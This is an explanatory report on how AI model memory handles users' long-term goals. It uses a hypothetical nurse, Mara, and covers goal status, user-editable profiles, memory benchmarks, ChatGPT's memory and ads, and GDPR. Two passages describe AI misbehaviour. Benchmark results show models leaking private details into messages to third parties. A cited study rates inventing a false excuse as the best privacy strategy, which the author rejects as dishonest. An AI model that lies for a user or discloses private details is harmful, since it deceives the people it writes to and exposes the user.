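| Review date | 17 April, then delete | 12 October, after the race | None |

The record keeps confidence (how likely it is that Mara ever held the goal) separate from status (whether she is still pursuing it). If a system instead just lowered an entry's score as it aged, it would treat a goal Mara stated clearly two years ago like a doubtful guess from last week.

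A goal's status can be active, paused, achieved or abandoned. Thurrott's *OpenAI is improving how ChatGPT's memory works* quotes an OpenAI example that shows why "paused" is necessary. OpenAI describes "I'm training for a marathon" and "I sprained my ankle" as memories that could contradict each other. They conflict if the user wants a training plan for this week, but she may still intend to run a marathon. A system that kept only the newer memory could delete a goal she had only paused.

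After Mara abandons the half-marathon, the assistant should mark the goal "abandoned" rather than delete it. Her twenty messages about training are still in her chat history, and a background process could infer the goal from them again. The label lets the system interpret those messages as being about a goal she has dropped. If Mara would rather have no entry, the assistant should delete it and explain that the system could infer the goal again from her old chats. The record omits why she stopped running because she asked the assistant not to save anything about her health.

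### Why goals don't expire

Software can update a travel plan from the calendar alone. In OpenAI's example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. With a goal, the assistant can use a date only to decide when to ask the user about it. Mara plans to become a midwife within five years, but by then she may have qualified, be a year behind or have changed her mind. The race date has the same limitation, since a runner who misses one race can enter another.

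Silence isn't a reliable sign of abandonment either. How much it means depends on how often the user would mention the goal if she still had it. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 per cent of people drop a goal in any six months, and that 95 per cent of those who do then stop mentioning it. Many people who still want to be midwives would also go six months without telling an assistant, say 60 per cent. Six silent months then raise the probability that Mara has dropped midwifery only from 20 to 28 per cent:

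(0.20 × 0.95) / (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.60) = 0.19 / 0.67 = 28%

The half-marathon is different because Mara used to write about it nearly every week. If only 10 per cent of people who were still training would go quiet for six months after that, the same calculation gives a 70 per cent chance that she has given it up. Three in ten people like her would still mean to run the race, and some of them would have joined a running club or switched to a different app. The assistant should stop bringing up the race, but it should ask her before changing the status to "abandoned".

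Jiang and colleagues recommend giving less weight to interests that fade. They traced 1,554 lasting interests through only 30 days of social-media activity and found that 13 per cent were fading, while 77 per cent kept recurring. Their advice makes sense for choosing posts in a feed, but a nurse on night shifts could easily go a month without doing anything about a five-year goal.

### How often memory systems use outdated information

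*From Recall to Forgetting* (Uddin, Shubham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether memory systems stop using information that is no longer valid. Its benchmark, Memora, simulates the conversations of ten invented professionals over a week, a month or a quarter. In the quarterly version, each professional has about 2,000 sessions and makes roughly 1,170 changes to what the assistant should remember, of which 37 per cent are updates or deletions. Goals, such as a budget or a fitness target, are one of three types of memory, alongside preferences and activities.

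Many tests of memory check only whether a response includes the right facts. Memora's score, called forgetting-aware memory accuracy (FAMA), also penalises outdated ones:

FAMA = max(0, P − λ × (1 − F))

P is the share of valid facts that the response includes, and F is the share of outdated facts that it leaves out. The weight λ is the number of outdated facts divided by the total number of facts checked. Suppose a question about Mara's exercise this winter has three valid facts and one outdated fact, the half-marathon. A response that included all three valid facts but built her training plan around the race would score 1 − 0.25 × 1 = 0.75. That is a high score for advice based on an abandoned goal, so a developer should also count such errors separately.

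On the Memora benchmark, six memory systems scored 40 to 72 out of 100 for recalling a week of conversations, but only 15 to 41 for recalling three months. With the longer history, their average penalty for outdated information, summed over Memora's three tasks, rose from 18 to 30 points. Uddin and colleagues examined 25 bad recommendations and found that 16 relied on outdated information.

Reasoning, which includes judging progress towards a goal, was the hardest task, and no system or model scored above 11 on it over a quarter. In one typical error, a user had logged several expenses against a monthly budget, and the system said they were within budget without working out how much was left. Mara would have the same trouble if she asked how close she was to saving her course fees.

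All six memory systems used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, to write their answers, so newer products may do better. The main scores are broken down by task rather than by type of memory, so it's unclear whether the systems handle goals worse than preferences. But Memora is easier than real life in one respect, because its users mention every change in a conversation. Mara said nothing when she stopped training, so a system with a perfect score on Memora could still list her half-marathon as active.

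More recent models make similar mistakes. In one PersonaMem-v3 test, the assistant had to answer without relying on a user's expired short-term interest. GPT-5.5 still relied on it in 26 per cent of cases with a written profile and 51 per cent with Mem0. Agents that searched the history themselves did so in 37 to 40 per cent. Jiang and colleagues conclude that memory entries should include how recent they are, what evidence counts against them and when to stop using them. One expired interest that models still used was practising Spanish, which could be preparation for one holiday or part of a plan to move abroad. The goal record could show which it was, but only if someone had asked the user.

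### Remembering a goal without using it

An assistant can also store the right goal and fail to use it. In an example from Feng and colleagues, a user asks for help with an email that mentions a peanut allergy. The assistant stores the allergy but later recommends pad thai with crushed peanuts.

They built the KnowAct benchmark to measure this gap, using 1,000 preferences belonging to 50 invented users. For each preference, a Know test asks about it directly, for example "Do I have any seasonal allergies?" An Act test presents a situation where the preference should matter, such as planning a spring picnic, but doesn't mention it. The utilisation rate is the share of preferences passing the Know test that also pass the Act test.

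Claude 4.6 Sonnet did best of the 16 systems but used only about two-thirds of the preferences it could recall. GPT-4o-mini used 16.3 per cent with the whole history in its prompt and 54.6 per cent when Mem0 gave it short extracted facts instead. The rate of use was lowest for health preferences, followed by emotional ones.

Claude recalled 99 per cent of preferences that users had stated outright, but only 49 per cent of those that came up incidentally, for example in an email they wanted polished. An assistant should therefore recall a goal that Mara stated in an interview much more easily than one she mentioned in passing in a request about her pension.

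Feng and colleagues then examined 722 cases in which the system with Mem0 had passed the Know test but failed the Act test. They first gave the model the original piece of conversation, which fixed 31 per cent of the failures. For the rest, they supplied the preference as a plain sentence, which fixed another 53 per cent of the 722, while the remaining 16 per cent still failed.

KnowAct tests preferences rather than goals, but its results support storing each goal as a short, explicit statement and show why the record needs a scope. Suppose Mara asks whether to take out a loan for a car. Her midwifery goal matters because she expects to live on less money while she studies, but a search for entries about cars or loans would probably miss it. If the goal's scope included "large purchases, working hours and moving", the system could find it.

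### When to leave a goal out

KnowAct gives credit when a response reflects a preference, so it doesn't test whether an assistant leaves one out when it should. PersonaMem-v3 tests this as well. For example, an assistant should not turn a question about buying a car into a lecture about the user's upcoming presentation. PersonaMem-v3's 200 artificial users are based on more than a million anonymised social-media events, which GPT-5.5 expanded into personalities, posts and chatbot conversations.

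Jiang and colleagues tested eight combinations of model and memory. On general questions that needed no personal information, the combinations scored between 75 and 87 per cent for leaving it out. When the user's history contained a sensitive event, such as a divorce, they scored between 38 and 77 per cent.

Adding a written profile lowered GPT-5.5's score across three tests of restraint from 75.4 per cent with the full history to 71.0 per cent, but raised Gemini 3.5 Flash's from 57.0 to 69.9 per cent. Gemini revealed private information in 36.6 per cent of its responses about sensitive events with the full history and in 6.5 per cent with a profile. Both models showed more restraint with a profile written by GPT-5.5 than with one written by Gemini. Developers therefore have to test each model with the memory it will use.

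Long-term goals are easy to overuse because they have some connection to almost everything. An assistant could mention midwifery when Mara asks about holidays, shoes or what to watch tonight. It should use the goal only when the goal would change the answer, as with the car loan but not a soup recipe.

When a goal changes the answer, the assistant should usually say so. PersonaMem-v3 counts remarks like "I know you like X" as failures because users may find them creepy, which is reasonable for tastes in music or food. But if an assistant silently recommends only law schools near Mara's hospital, she can't tell that it is relying on a false entry. "I've left out courses in other cities because you don't want to move yet" may sound a little stiff, but it lets her reply that her brother has started law school and she can move now.

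## Profiles that users can read and edit

Mara can correct an assumption that the assistant mentions in a response, but she would have to read its profile of her to find the ones it doesn't mention.

In *Scrutability for Personalised Interfaces* (2001), Judy Kay of the University of Sydney argued for scrutable user models, which people can inspect and control. She imagined a reader, Jane, whose electronic newspaper picks stories for her. If it shows her news of a Flipper film, Jane should be able to find out that the program inferred she likes such films from her high ratings of several of them, and she should be able to change that conclusion. Kay's main reason was that people should feel in control, since anyone who knows that software has adapted a page to them will wonder what other readers see. Her group's models recorded the sources behind each conclusion so that the interface could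 explain it.

Many recommender systems represent a user as a long list of numbers, which the user couldn't interpret even if they saw it. *On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation* (Radlinski, Balog and colleagues, 2022) proposes replacing the numbers with text short and clear enough for the user to review and edit. In one example, a user liked *The Shawshank Redemption*, so a film service writes in his profile that he likes films about prison. He deletes that and adds that he enjoys positive science fiction.

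A text profile can also state an aspiration that past behaviour doesn't show. Mara could write "be a midwife within five years", which ratings of her old choices couldn't express. Radlinski and colleagues wanted the system to base its recommendations on this text alone, so that changing a sentence would change the results. They also suggested separating what the user has stated or confirmed from what the system has only inferred.

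Their paper is mostly argument, with a small demonstration. *Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations Using Natural Language User Profiles* (2024) tested a similar system on film and travel reviews and found that it performed about as well as popular alternatives. But language models wrote and edited the profiles instead of users, so the test doesn't show whether real people would correct their own profiles.

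### Five ways to show a profile

| Design | What it does well | Main weakness for long-term goals |
|---|---|---|
| List of facts | The user can delete one entry without touching the rest | It grows too long to check, and a career plan looks no more important than a favourite coffee |
| Prose summary | It is quick to read | It leaves things out, and one sentence can blend a stated goal with a guess |
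| Goal board, with a card for each goal | It shows which goals are active, paused or abandoned | People without a particular goal may feel they should fill it |
| Instructions written by the user | It contains only what she chose to write | She may never write it, or never update it |
| Conversation about the profile | She can ask why an entry is there and object in her own words | The assistant's answer may leave out the entry that matters |

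An assistant can combine these designs. For goals, a board of cards is probably the best starting point because a user has few enough goals to check each one, and each card has room for the goal's source and status. The user could still edit a card by talking to the assistant.

In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), users of a research assistant called MyScholarQA can edit or switch off each inference it makes about them. They can do the same with the assistant's plan for personalising a report, and the finished report highlights the personalised parts. The switch would be useful for goals, because Mara may occasionally want advice that ignores midwifery while keeping it as her goal.

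### What an edit changes in ChatGPT

ChatGPT's memory summary is easy to read, but it doesn't include everything that ChatGPT can draw on. OpenAI says the summary may omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary, or taken from sources that the page doesn't display individually. The system that Radlinski and colleagues propose, by contrast, uses only the text that the user reads. In ChatGPT, Mara could read an accurate summary that doesn't mention law school and still get suggestions based on her questions about admissions.

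Showing users their entire profile would be impractical. The system that Monteiro and colleagues built to study ChatGPT histories produced an average of 411 inferences per person from about 208 messages. Reading them at ten seconds each would take more than an hour. A reasonable compromise would be to summarise most of the profile but list every long-term goal in full.

OpenAI's documentation distinguishes between several ways of removing information, and most of them leave something behind.

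| Action | What it changes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Select "Don't mention this again" | ChatGPT refers to the information less | The original source |
| Delete a chat | The chat is gone | Any separate saved memory that came from it |
| Delete a saved memory | ChatGPT stops using that memory | Mentions in past chats, and possibly a log for up to 30 days |
| Select "Delete and turn off memory" | The remembered information in the summary is gone, and memory is off | Past chats, which ChatGPT may use to form new memories if the user turns memory back on |

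Users can also correct the summary by typing in a text field or highlighting a passage. OpenAI doesn't explain whether a correction will last when ChatGPT next updates its memory from the same past chats. One user reported on OpenAI's forum, in *Allow Users to Edit Chat Memory Summaries*, that the update field changed nothing, but they may have been using an earlier version of the page. Tech Dev Notes (2026), an independent changelog, dates the current editing controls to 12 June 2026.

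"Don't mention this again" is a poor way to reject a false goal. If Mara selects it for law school, ChatGPT should bring up the subject less, but she hasn't told it that the goal is false. She might select the same option for a real goal she is tired of hearing about.

### How people reacted to their own inferences

Monteiro and colleagues also used a tool called the Reflective Layer to ask the 18 ChatGPT users how they felt about the 215 inferences whose accuracy they had judged. In a 90-minute session, each person explored the inferences and the messages they were based on, then rated about 12: two each on identity, psychological traits, interests, behaviour, relationships and goals.

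Participants were more interested than distressed. On five-point scales, they averaged 4.33 for feeling interested, 1.67 for upset and 1.72 for afraid. One compared the experience to reading a journal, because it showed patterns they hadn't noticed in their own chats. Average comfort with the inferences was 4.0, but 14 of the 18 participants were uncomfortable with at least one inference.

People were much less comfortable with intrusive inferences when those inferences also surprised them. Comfort averaged 1.74 for the 23 inferences that people found both intrusive and surprising, 3.17 for the 12 that were intrusive but unsurprising, and 4.82 for the 82 that were neither. This suggests that an assistant could reduce discomfort by showing how it reached a conclusion, though the study didn't compare versions with and without an explanation.

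About one inference in ten (22 of 215) was inaccurate and made people uncomfortable. Another 15 were accurate, but people were uncomfortable that the system had made them. People considered 166 inferences accurate but saw little value in the system knowing 23 of these.

Some of the errors closely resemble Mara's law-school entry. One participant had asked for ideas for a course on acting for business, and the system inferred an interest in acting. In other cases, it drew conclusions from messages another person had written on a shared account. Participants objected when the system treated text they had entered for a task as a description of themselves.

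They also cared about how an inference would be used. Comfort averaged 3.75 when the AI company used it to improve conversations, 2.58 when advertisers used it, and 2.34 when other tools used it to act on the person's behalf.

The paper doesn't report separate accuracy or comfort figures for goals. People were most willing to share inferences about their interests and least willing to share those about their relationships, but their willingness to share inferences about goals showed no consistent pattern. One participant was happy for an assistant to use long-term professional goals but wanted personal life kept private. A single privacy setting for all goals would suit that person badly because it would treat wanting to be a midwife the same as wanting a child.

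Participants wanted to correct some inferences, restrict the use of others and let some expire. Monteiro and colleagues recommend showing each new inference with its evidence and letting the user accept or reject it before the assistant relies on it. Participants used such evidence to tell whether the system had misread a message or made something up. But a user with 411 inferences could hardly approve each one.

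The sample was small, fairly young and very familiar with AI. The inferences came from a research system and may differ from those ChatGPT makes. Participants also read the inferences in a paid session devoted to that task, so the study shows how people react to a profile put in front of them, but not whether they would look for it themselves.

### A goal board for a single conversation

*OnGoal* (Coscia, Guo and colleagues, 2025) adds a panel of goals to a chat window. After each message, a language model infers the user's goals, merges them with earlier ones, and checks whether the assistant's response satisfies, contradicts or ignores them. The user can lock a goal so that merging can't change it, mark it complete so that the system stops checking it, or restore one that an earlier merge removed.

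These controls would also suit long-term goals. A lock could protect Mara's wording when the assistant rewrites its profile of her. Marking her midwifery goal complete would stop the assistant from suggesting courses after she qualified.

However, the experiment didn't test the goal controls. Twenty people, most of them students, used a chatbot to write an article for two imaginary bosses with conflicting demands, such as formal and informal language. Half used OnGoal, and half used a plainer chat window that listed the same goals but didn't evaluate progress. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers loaded and locked six goals in advance and disabled the buttons for locking, completing and restoring goals.

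OnGoal's users reported less mental demand than the other group (2.7 compared with 3.9). When they checked their answers after the task, they spent longer reviewing whether earlier responses had met a goal (about 30 seconds compared with 17). But by the system's own evaluation, responses satisfied about the same number of goals in both groups (3.7 and 3.8).

Users also trusted the evaluations least. They rated the accuracy of the inferred goals at 4.1 out of 5 and the evaluations at 2.9. One participant reported "fighting the LLM for what I wanted", while another read the system's explanation and decided that a goal had been met after all. Such an explanation may help when someone is checking an article. If a board evaluated Mara's progress towards midwifery, she might accept the result in the same way, even though it was based only on what she had told the system.

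OnGoal's goals are questions, requests, offers and suggestions that last for one conversation, so most are closer to momentary requests than to long-term goals. The study supports letting people see what a system is trying to do for them, but it doesn't show that they would maintain a board of life goals for years.

### Whether people look

The best available count of how often people inspect a profile comes from Tutor, a teaching program at the University of Sydney. It adapted lessons to students' answers to a few questions and let them see what it had changed. *How to give the user a sense of control over the personalization* reports that, of the 113 students who registered for a field trial, 29 per cent explored the adaptation, and 27 per cent of those checked what the program had included or left out. That is about nine students, or 8 per cent of those registered. The paper doesn't report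 how many changed their answers.

Poor design may explain part of this. When five people tested a later version, three needed help finding the link that explained how the program had adapted a page. One never worked out how to return to the profile. Three were unsure whether or how they could change the adaptation, even though a message at the top of the profile page said they could. Most understood the explanations once they found them.

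Tutor is more than twenty years old, and its profile held only what students had told it. People may be more curious about what a chatbot has inferred from their private conversations, as participants in the Reflective Layer study were. But someone who looks once out of curiosity may not come back every few months to check for mistakes. No comparable figures seem to be public for ChatGPT's memory page.

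If few people look, an edit button can make a profile seem more reliable than it is. Suppose that 8 per cent of users open their profile and that they catch half of its false entries, roughly the rate at which people corrected altered answers in the political choice-blindness experiment. Users would then correct only 4 per cent of all false entries. In the corrected audit of Mara's profile, about 55 per cent of the entries were right. With the same starting point, the probability that an entry nobody has corrected is right would be

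0.55 / (0.55 + 0.45 × 0.96) = 56%

Developers can therefore infer almost nothing from the absence of a correction. A developer who saw very few corrections might still conclude that the profiles were accurate, or blame users for errors they could have fixed. It would help to record whether the user has ever seen an entry, so that developers can distinguish entries the user chose not to change from those the user hasn't yet seen.

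### Asking at the moment of use

The assistant could show Mara a profile entry when it is about to use it, instead of waiting for her to read her profile. She would then have only one entry to check. For example, before recommending evening classes, the assistant could say, "I have a note that you may be applying to law school. Is that for you, for someone else, or neither?"

OpenAI says users may be able to mark the sources behind a personalised ChatGPT response as relevant or not relevant. But they have to open the sources to do so, and ChatGPT has already written the response by then. MyScholarQA shows users how it plans to personalise a response before writing it, which is better for goals because a wrong goal can misdirect the whole response.

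If half of users read such a prompt carefully and half of those caught a false goal, they would correct 25 per cent of the false goals that came up, compared with 4 per cent under the earlier assumptions. These figures are invented, and nobody seems to have tested such prompts with long-term goals. The advantage could disappear if the prompts came so often that people dismissed them unread. Monteiro and colleagues raise the same concern about asking permission for every action an outside tool takes.

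The assistant should therefore use such prompts only for goals that would change a response, and it should remember the answers. Mara still needs somewhere to add midwifery, since the profile has no midwifery entry for a prompt to show.

### Mara's profile before and after correction

Suppose Mara has never had a goal interview, and the assistant has built her profile from her chat history alone. A prompt about law school leads her to open the goal board. It lists a false goal and an outdated one, and it is missing midwifery, which should be there.

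| Goal | Before | What Mara does | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law school | "Wants to go to law school"; inferred from questions about admissions and loans; active | Selects "Not my goal" and adds "It's for my brother" | Rejected; the assistant can't infer it again from questions about his application |
| Half-marathon | "Run the half-marathon on 11 October"; stated in February; active | Selects "Not any more" | Abandoned; the assistant mentions it only if she brings up running |
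| Midwifery | No entry | Types "Be a midwife within five years" | Stated in her own words, dated and locked; active |

The board needs separate options for a goal Mara never had, like the first, and a goal she once had, like the second. If she could only delete them, the assistant wouldn't learn which was which.

Unlike deletion, "Not my goal" also stops the assistant from inferring again from Mara's old chats that she wants to go to law school. The mark stores a short statement that she isn't applying to law school herself, with the date and links to the messages that caused the mistake. Before the assistant saves an inferred goal, it compares it with those she has rejected. It should compare meanings as well as words, or "considering a legal career" could be saved as a new goal. If there is a match, the assistant discards the inferred goal, even if she keeps asking about her brother's essays.

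Only a clear statement from Mara about herself should reopen the question. If two years from now she writes, "I've decided to apply to law school too", the assistant should accept that she has changed her mind. Otherwise, the mark meant to protect her from a false goal would stop the assistant from learning a real one.

The rejected goal will return in different words if matching is too narrow, while overly broad matching might block a new goal, such as learning employment law to help colleagues on her ward. A developer could test for both problems by rejecting goals in trial accounts, continuing to send related messages, and counting how many rejected goals return and how many new ones the system wrongly blocks.

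The mark is itself a stored fact about Mara, and her explanation adds one about her brother. She should be able to delete just the explanation or both.

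## Privacy costs of recording goals

Somebody else could learn about Mara from any entry on her goal board, including the one she rejected. Unlike her address, her goals show what she plans to do, sometimes before she has told her family or employer.

### Why goals reveal so much

A goal often reveals the situation that led to it. It also reveals plans that others can act on first, and what the person might pay or tolerate to achieve it.

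| Goal | What it discloses | How someone could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Have a child | Family plans, and perhaps fertility treatment | An employer could pass her over for promotion |
| Get divorced | Trouble in a marriage, perhaps before the spouse knows | The spouse could move money before she files |
| Find a new job | Dissatisfaction, and an intention to leave | A manager could give her training place to someone else |
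| Stay sober | A past or present problem with alcohol | A seller of dubious treatments could approach her in a bad week |

A recorded goal can cause harm even if it is wrong. If Mara's manager saw "wants to go to law school", he might stop considering her for the ward manager's job, even though the law school application was her brother's.

An assistant can also infer sensitive information from requests that don't state it. In an example from Monteiro and colleagues, Alice asks for help with an email requesting sick leave, and the model can infer things about her health, her role at work and her relationship with her manager. One participant in their study felt that an inference about legal records and gender identity was a violation, particularly in the current political climate. Another didn't want anybody to know about unpublished research plans. Both inferences were accurate, so an option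 to correct errors wouldn't have helped.

### What ChatGPT stored about 80 people

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,050 memories that ChatGPT had saved about its users. The researchers recruited 80 regular users through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use. The participants requested their data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, and donated copies to the researchers. The memories came from 65 of the 80 participants.

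| Finding | How the researchers measured it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT created 96% of the memories on its own initiative | They searched users' messages for words such as "remember" and "save" | A request in other words would count as ChatGPT's initiative |
| 28% contained personal data | GPT-4o applied the GDPR's definitions | GPT-4o agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time |
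| 52% contained psychological information | GPT-4o looked for mental states such as desires, beliefs and emotions | A simple preference counts as a desire |
| 84% were grounded in what the user had said | They calculated how many of a memory's words also appeared in the user's history | Shared words don't guarantee the same meaning |

Desires appeared in 73 per cent of the psychological memories, or roughly 780 memories, about 38 per cent of the total. The category combines tastes with aspirations, so the study doesn't show how many were long-term goals, but it does suggest that a large part of what ChatGPT kept was about what people want. Dash and colleagues point out that an advertising platform can work with broad interests, whereas an assistant needs to know a person's individual aims to hold a coherent conversation over months.

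The 28 per cent figure probably understates the share of memories that legally count as personal data. The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identifiable person, so nearly every memory in someone's account should qualify, even "prefers short answers". The figure makes more sense as the share of memories that contain obvious personal details, such as a name.

More worryingly, 7 per cent of memories contained data in the GDPR's special categories, such as health or religion, and 54 per cent of participants had at least one such memory. OpenAI's policy was that ChatGPT should not save sensitive information unless the user asked it to.

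The 84 per cent figure doesn't show that the memories were true. A false entry about law school could score well because Mara had typed most of the words herself. The comparison also included earlier memories, so one mistaken memory could make the next look well grounded. In a separate check, GPT-4o judged that users had stated the content of 77 per cent of the memories, either directly or in other words. It classed another 14 per cent as logical inferences and found weak or no support for the other 9 per cent. For example, after one user asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT saved that the user liked Nirvana.

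The study has other limits. People with the most to hide were probably less willing to donate their chats. Almost all participants lived in Europe or the United States, and 58 of the 80 were men. The data came from ChatGPT's older list of saved memories, which OpenAI has since begun to replace. The study covers only what ChatGPT stored, so it can't show whether any of it reached someone else or did harm.

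### One goal, four recipients

Storing a goal doesn't necessarily violate a person's privacy. Under contextual integrity, a theory the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004, privacy depends on whether information flows as people expect in the setting where they shared it. A patient doesn't lose privacy by telling her doctor about her drinking, but she does if the doctor tells her employer.

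Under the theory, whether a flow of information is acceptable depends on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind it is, and the terms on which it is shared. Changing one of these can make an acceptable flow unacceptable. Mara's goal of becoming a midwife could reach four recipients.

| Recipient | What Mara would expect | What would break that expectation |
|---|---|---|
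| The assistant | It uses the goal to advise her | It mentions the goal in an answer that she asked for on a colleague's behalf |
| Her employer, the hospital | She will tell them herself when she is ready | The assistant includes the goal in her application for the ward manager's job |
| An advertiser | It learns nothing about her individually | It gets a list of nurses who expect to retrain |
| A third-party app that plans her shifts | It receives the evenings when she can't work | The assistant also passes on the reason |

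Mara may want to mention a goal in one message to her employer but not in another. For example, she may want to leave it out of a job application this year but include it in a request for a reference next year. An assistant therefore can't just label the goal "private" or "shareable" once and apply that label everywhere.

Users' reactions fit this theory fairly well. Twelve of the 18 people in the study by Monteiro and colleagues objected to inferences about parts of their lives that they didn't associate with the assistant. One participant accepted that the platform would learn personal things in exchange for help with emails. Participants were also less comfortable with advertisers and outside apps using the same inferences. The terms of sharing also matter. In *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), Tran and colleagues presented scenarios to 300 ChatGPT users and found that safeguards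 such as anonymisation affected their judgements more than the recipient's trustworthiness did.

However, expectations are a poor guide to new technology. Few people have a settled view of what an assistant may do with a five-year goal, and a company could change their expectations by using memory for advertising until people got used to it. Nissenbaum therefore also asks whether a new flow of information serves the purpose of the setting. Helping a lender find Mara doesn't serve that purpose, because she shared her goal to get advice.

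### Whether assistants reveal details in the wrong setting

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) is the main benchmark for these privacy costs. It uses ten fictional people with an average of 147 personal details each, on subjects such as health, money and relationships. A model received all of a person's details and wrote messages for particular purposes, such as applying to a loan officer for a loan.

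For each message, some details were necessary and others were inappropriate to share. GPT-5 sorted the details while playing three kinds of people with different attitudes to privacy, and the researchers scored only those on which all three agreed. Their violation rate is the share of details that a model revealed at least once where it should have withheld them, across all tasks and five attempts at each. Their completeness score is the average share of necessary details that the model included.

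| Model | Violation rate | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 43.9% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

GPT-4o revealed the fewest inappropriate details, but it also left out more necessary details than any other model. When told to protect privacy, models tended to share everything or nothing. GPT-5 was better at choosing the right subject than at choosing the right details within it. In messages to a financial aid office, it included about 82 per cent of the necessary financial details, but also about 14 per cent of those it should have withheld.

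The violation rate is high partly because one leak is enough to count. If a detail has probability p of leaking in each message, and the messages are independent, the probability that it leaks at least once in n messages is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose the assistant has a 2 per cent chance of mentioning midwifery in each message it writes to Mara's hospital. After 50 messages, the chance that it has done so at least once is 64 per cent. A leak rate that looks acceptable in a short test can therefore be too high for an assistant that someone uses for years.

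GPT-5's violation rate was 9.6 per cent with one attempt at each task and 25.1 per cent with five. If every detail had been equally likely to leak, the rate with five attempts would have been about 40 per cent. Some details were therefore much more likely to leak than others, so developers have a reason to identify them.

Training can reduce these leaks. *It Takes Two* (2026) reports that a small model's violation rate on CIMemories fell from about 26 per cent to below 5 per cent. But *Privacy Collapse* (2026) found that training a model to be more helpful can make it disclose private details unprompted, such as by mentioning an inheritance dispute in a visa application. Developers should therefore repeat privacy tests whenever they update a model.

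These results come from invented profiles, and the models in the table date from 2025 or earlier. The benchmark also gave each model every stored detail, which a well-designed product wouldn't do. *BenchPreS*, which tests whether models apply a user's stored preferences in messages to other people, reports that even frontier models struggle to recognise when those preferences are inappropriate.

### What to write instead

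Suppose Mara asks the assistant to request a Thursday off so she can attend a midwifery open day. The assistant could leave out the reason, give a vague one ("an educational commitment") or invent one ("a dental appointment"). *Say Something Else* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared these strategies in 792 scenarios with seven models. A simulated recipient asked two ordinary follow-up questions, and another model then tried to guess the private detail.

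Follow-up questions helped the other model most when the assistant had given a vague answer, raising the share of details that model guessed exactly by an average of 11.8 percentage points. The average increase was 8.3 points when the assistant had left out the reason and 3.9 when it had invented one. Xiao and colleagues rate inventing a reason as the best strategy overall because it protects the detail and satisfies the recipient.

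That recommendation is hard to accept for a real assistant, because it means lying to Mara's manager. The researchers' scoring gives credit for a believable reply and doesn't penalise dishonesty. Leaving out the reason is a better default, and their own results support it. It leaked the least in all seven models, even after the follow-up questions, on their combined measure, which gives half credit for guessing the right category. The assistant can write "I'd like to request Thursday off" and let Mara decide what to say if her manager asks why.

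A model's output may reveal a detail from its prompt without mentioning it. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) gave a model random sets of 15 memories from a user's profile. An observer could sometimes infer from the output that a particular memory had been in the prompt, even though the output never discussed it. When a task doesn't need a goal, keeping it out of the prompt is therefore safer than relying on the model not to mention it.

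### Advertising and training

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, the ads can appear for adults on the Free and Go plans but not on more expensive plans. If a user has turned on memory and personalised ads, ChatGPT may use memories and recent chats to choose an ad. In May 2026, OpenAI said it planned to extend the tests to the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. Personalised ads were not initially available in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

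OpenAI says that advertisers receive only totals such as views and clicks, never users' chats, memories or names, and that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* says the system matches topics to ads without sharing those topics with advertisers. Users can stop ChatGPT from using past chats and memory for advertising, or they can turn off personalisation, though the current conversation still influences the ads.

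These rules block handing Mara's goal to an advertiser, but an advertiser might still learn something from a click. If OpenAI's system showed a lender's ad mainly to people who planned to retrain, the lender could guess that a visitor who arrived through the ad was one of them. The Keyword, an online publication, reports that OpenAI's US privacy policy of 30 April 2026 allows the company to receive purchase data from advertisers and share identifiers, such as cookie and device IDs, with marketing partners.

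OpenAI also keeps ads away from conversations about health, mental health and politics. It doesn't say whether a remembered goal, such as staying sober, could influence an ad in an unrelated conversation. A person who told ChatGPT about that goal in 2025 did so before ChatGPT carried ads, so the terms on which they shared it have changed.

Companies may also train models on conversations in which users describe their goals. OpenAI and Anthropic let people with personal accounts choose whether to allow this. When Anthropic introduced this choice in 2025, it also began keeping data for up to five years if the user agreed to training. Deleting a goal from a profile doesn't remove its influence from a model already trained on the conversation.

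### What European law requires

The GDPR covers both stated and inferred goals, whether they are true or false. Its definition of profiling includes the automated analysis or prediction of a person's interests, health, behaviour or economic situation, which fits goal inference well. A company needs a legal basis for such profiling, and must limit the data to what its purpose requires, keep it accurate, and delete or anonymise it when the purpose no longer requires it.

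Stricter rules apply to the special categories, which include health, sex life, sexual orientation, religious beliefs, political opinions and trade-union membership. A company may process such data only if an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. The goal "stay sober" would usually count as health data. "Get divorced" and "find a new job" usually wouldn't fall into a special category, though disclosing them to the wrong person could do as much damage.

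The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted these categories broadly. It ruled in 2022 that they include information that reveals something sensitive indirectly, such as a partner's name that indicates someone's sexual orientation. It ruled in 2023, in a case about Meta, that the prohibition applies whether or not the information revealed is correct. An assistant that wrongly recorded "wants to stop drinking" could therefore still be processing health data. It's less clear how strong an inference must be to count. If a request for an alcohol-free cocktail were enough, almost every chat history would contain sensitive data.

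The GDPR also gives Mara several rights over the law-school entry.

| Right | What she can ask the company to do | The difficulty with an inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Give her a copy of the entry and any available information about its source | If the system infers the goal afresh each time, there may be no entry to copy |
| Correction | Correct "wants to go to law school" | The company might argue that "may be applying to law school" was a fair guess |
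| Erasure | Delete the entry, for example if the company no longer needs it | The system may infer it again from her old chats |
| Objection | Stop using the goal for direct marketing | The entry itself may remain |

European regulators' guidelines on profiling, revised in 2018, confirm that the rights to correction and erasure cover the profile itself as well as the data behind it. The right to data portability covers only data the person provided, so an export under that right could omit everything the assistant inferred. If a bank used software alone to refuse Mara a loan because of an inferred goal, the GDPR's restrictions on automated decisions would probably apply.

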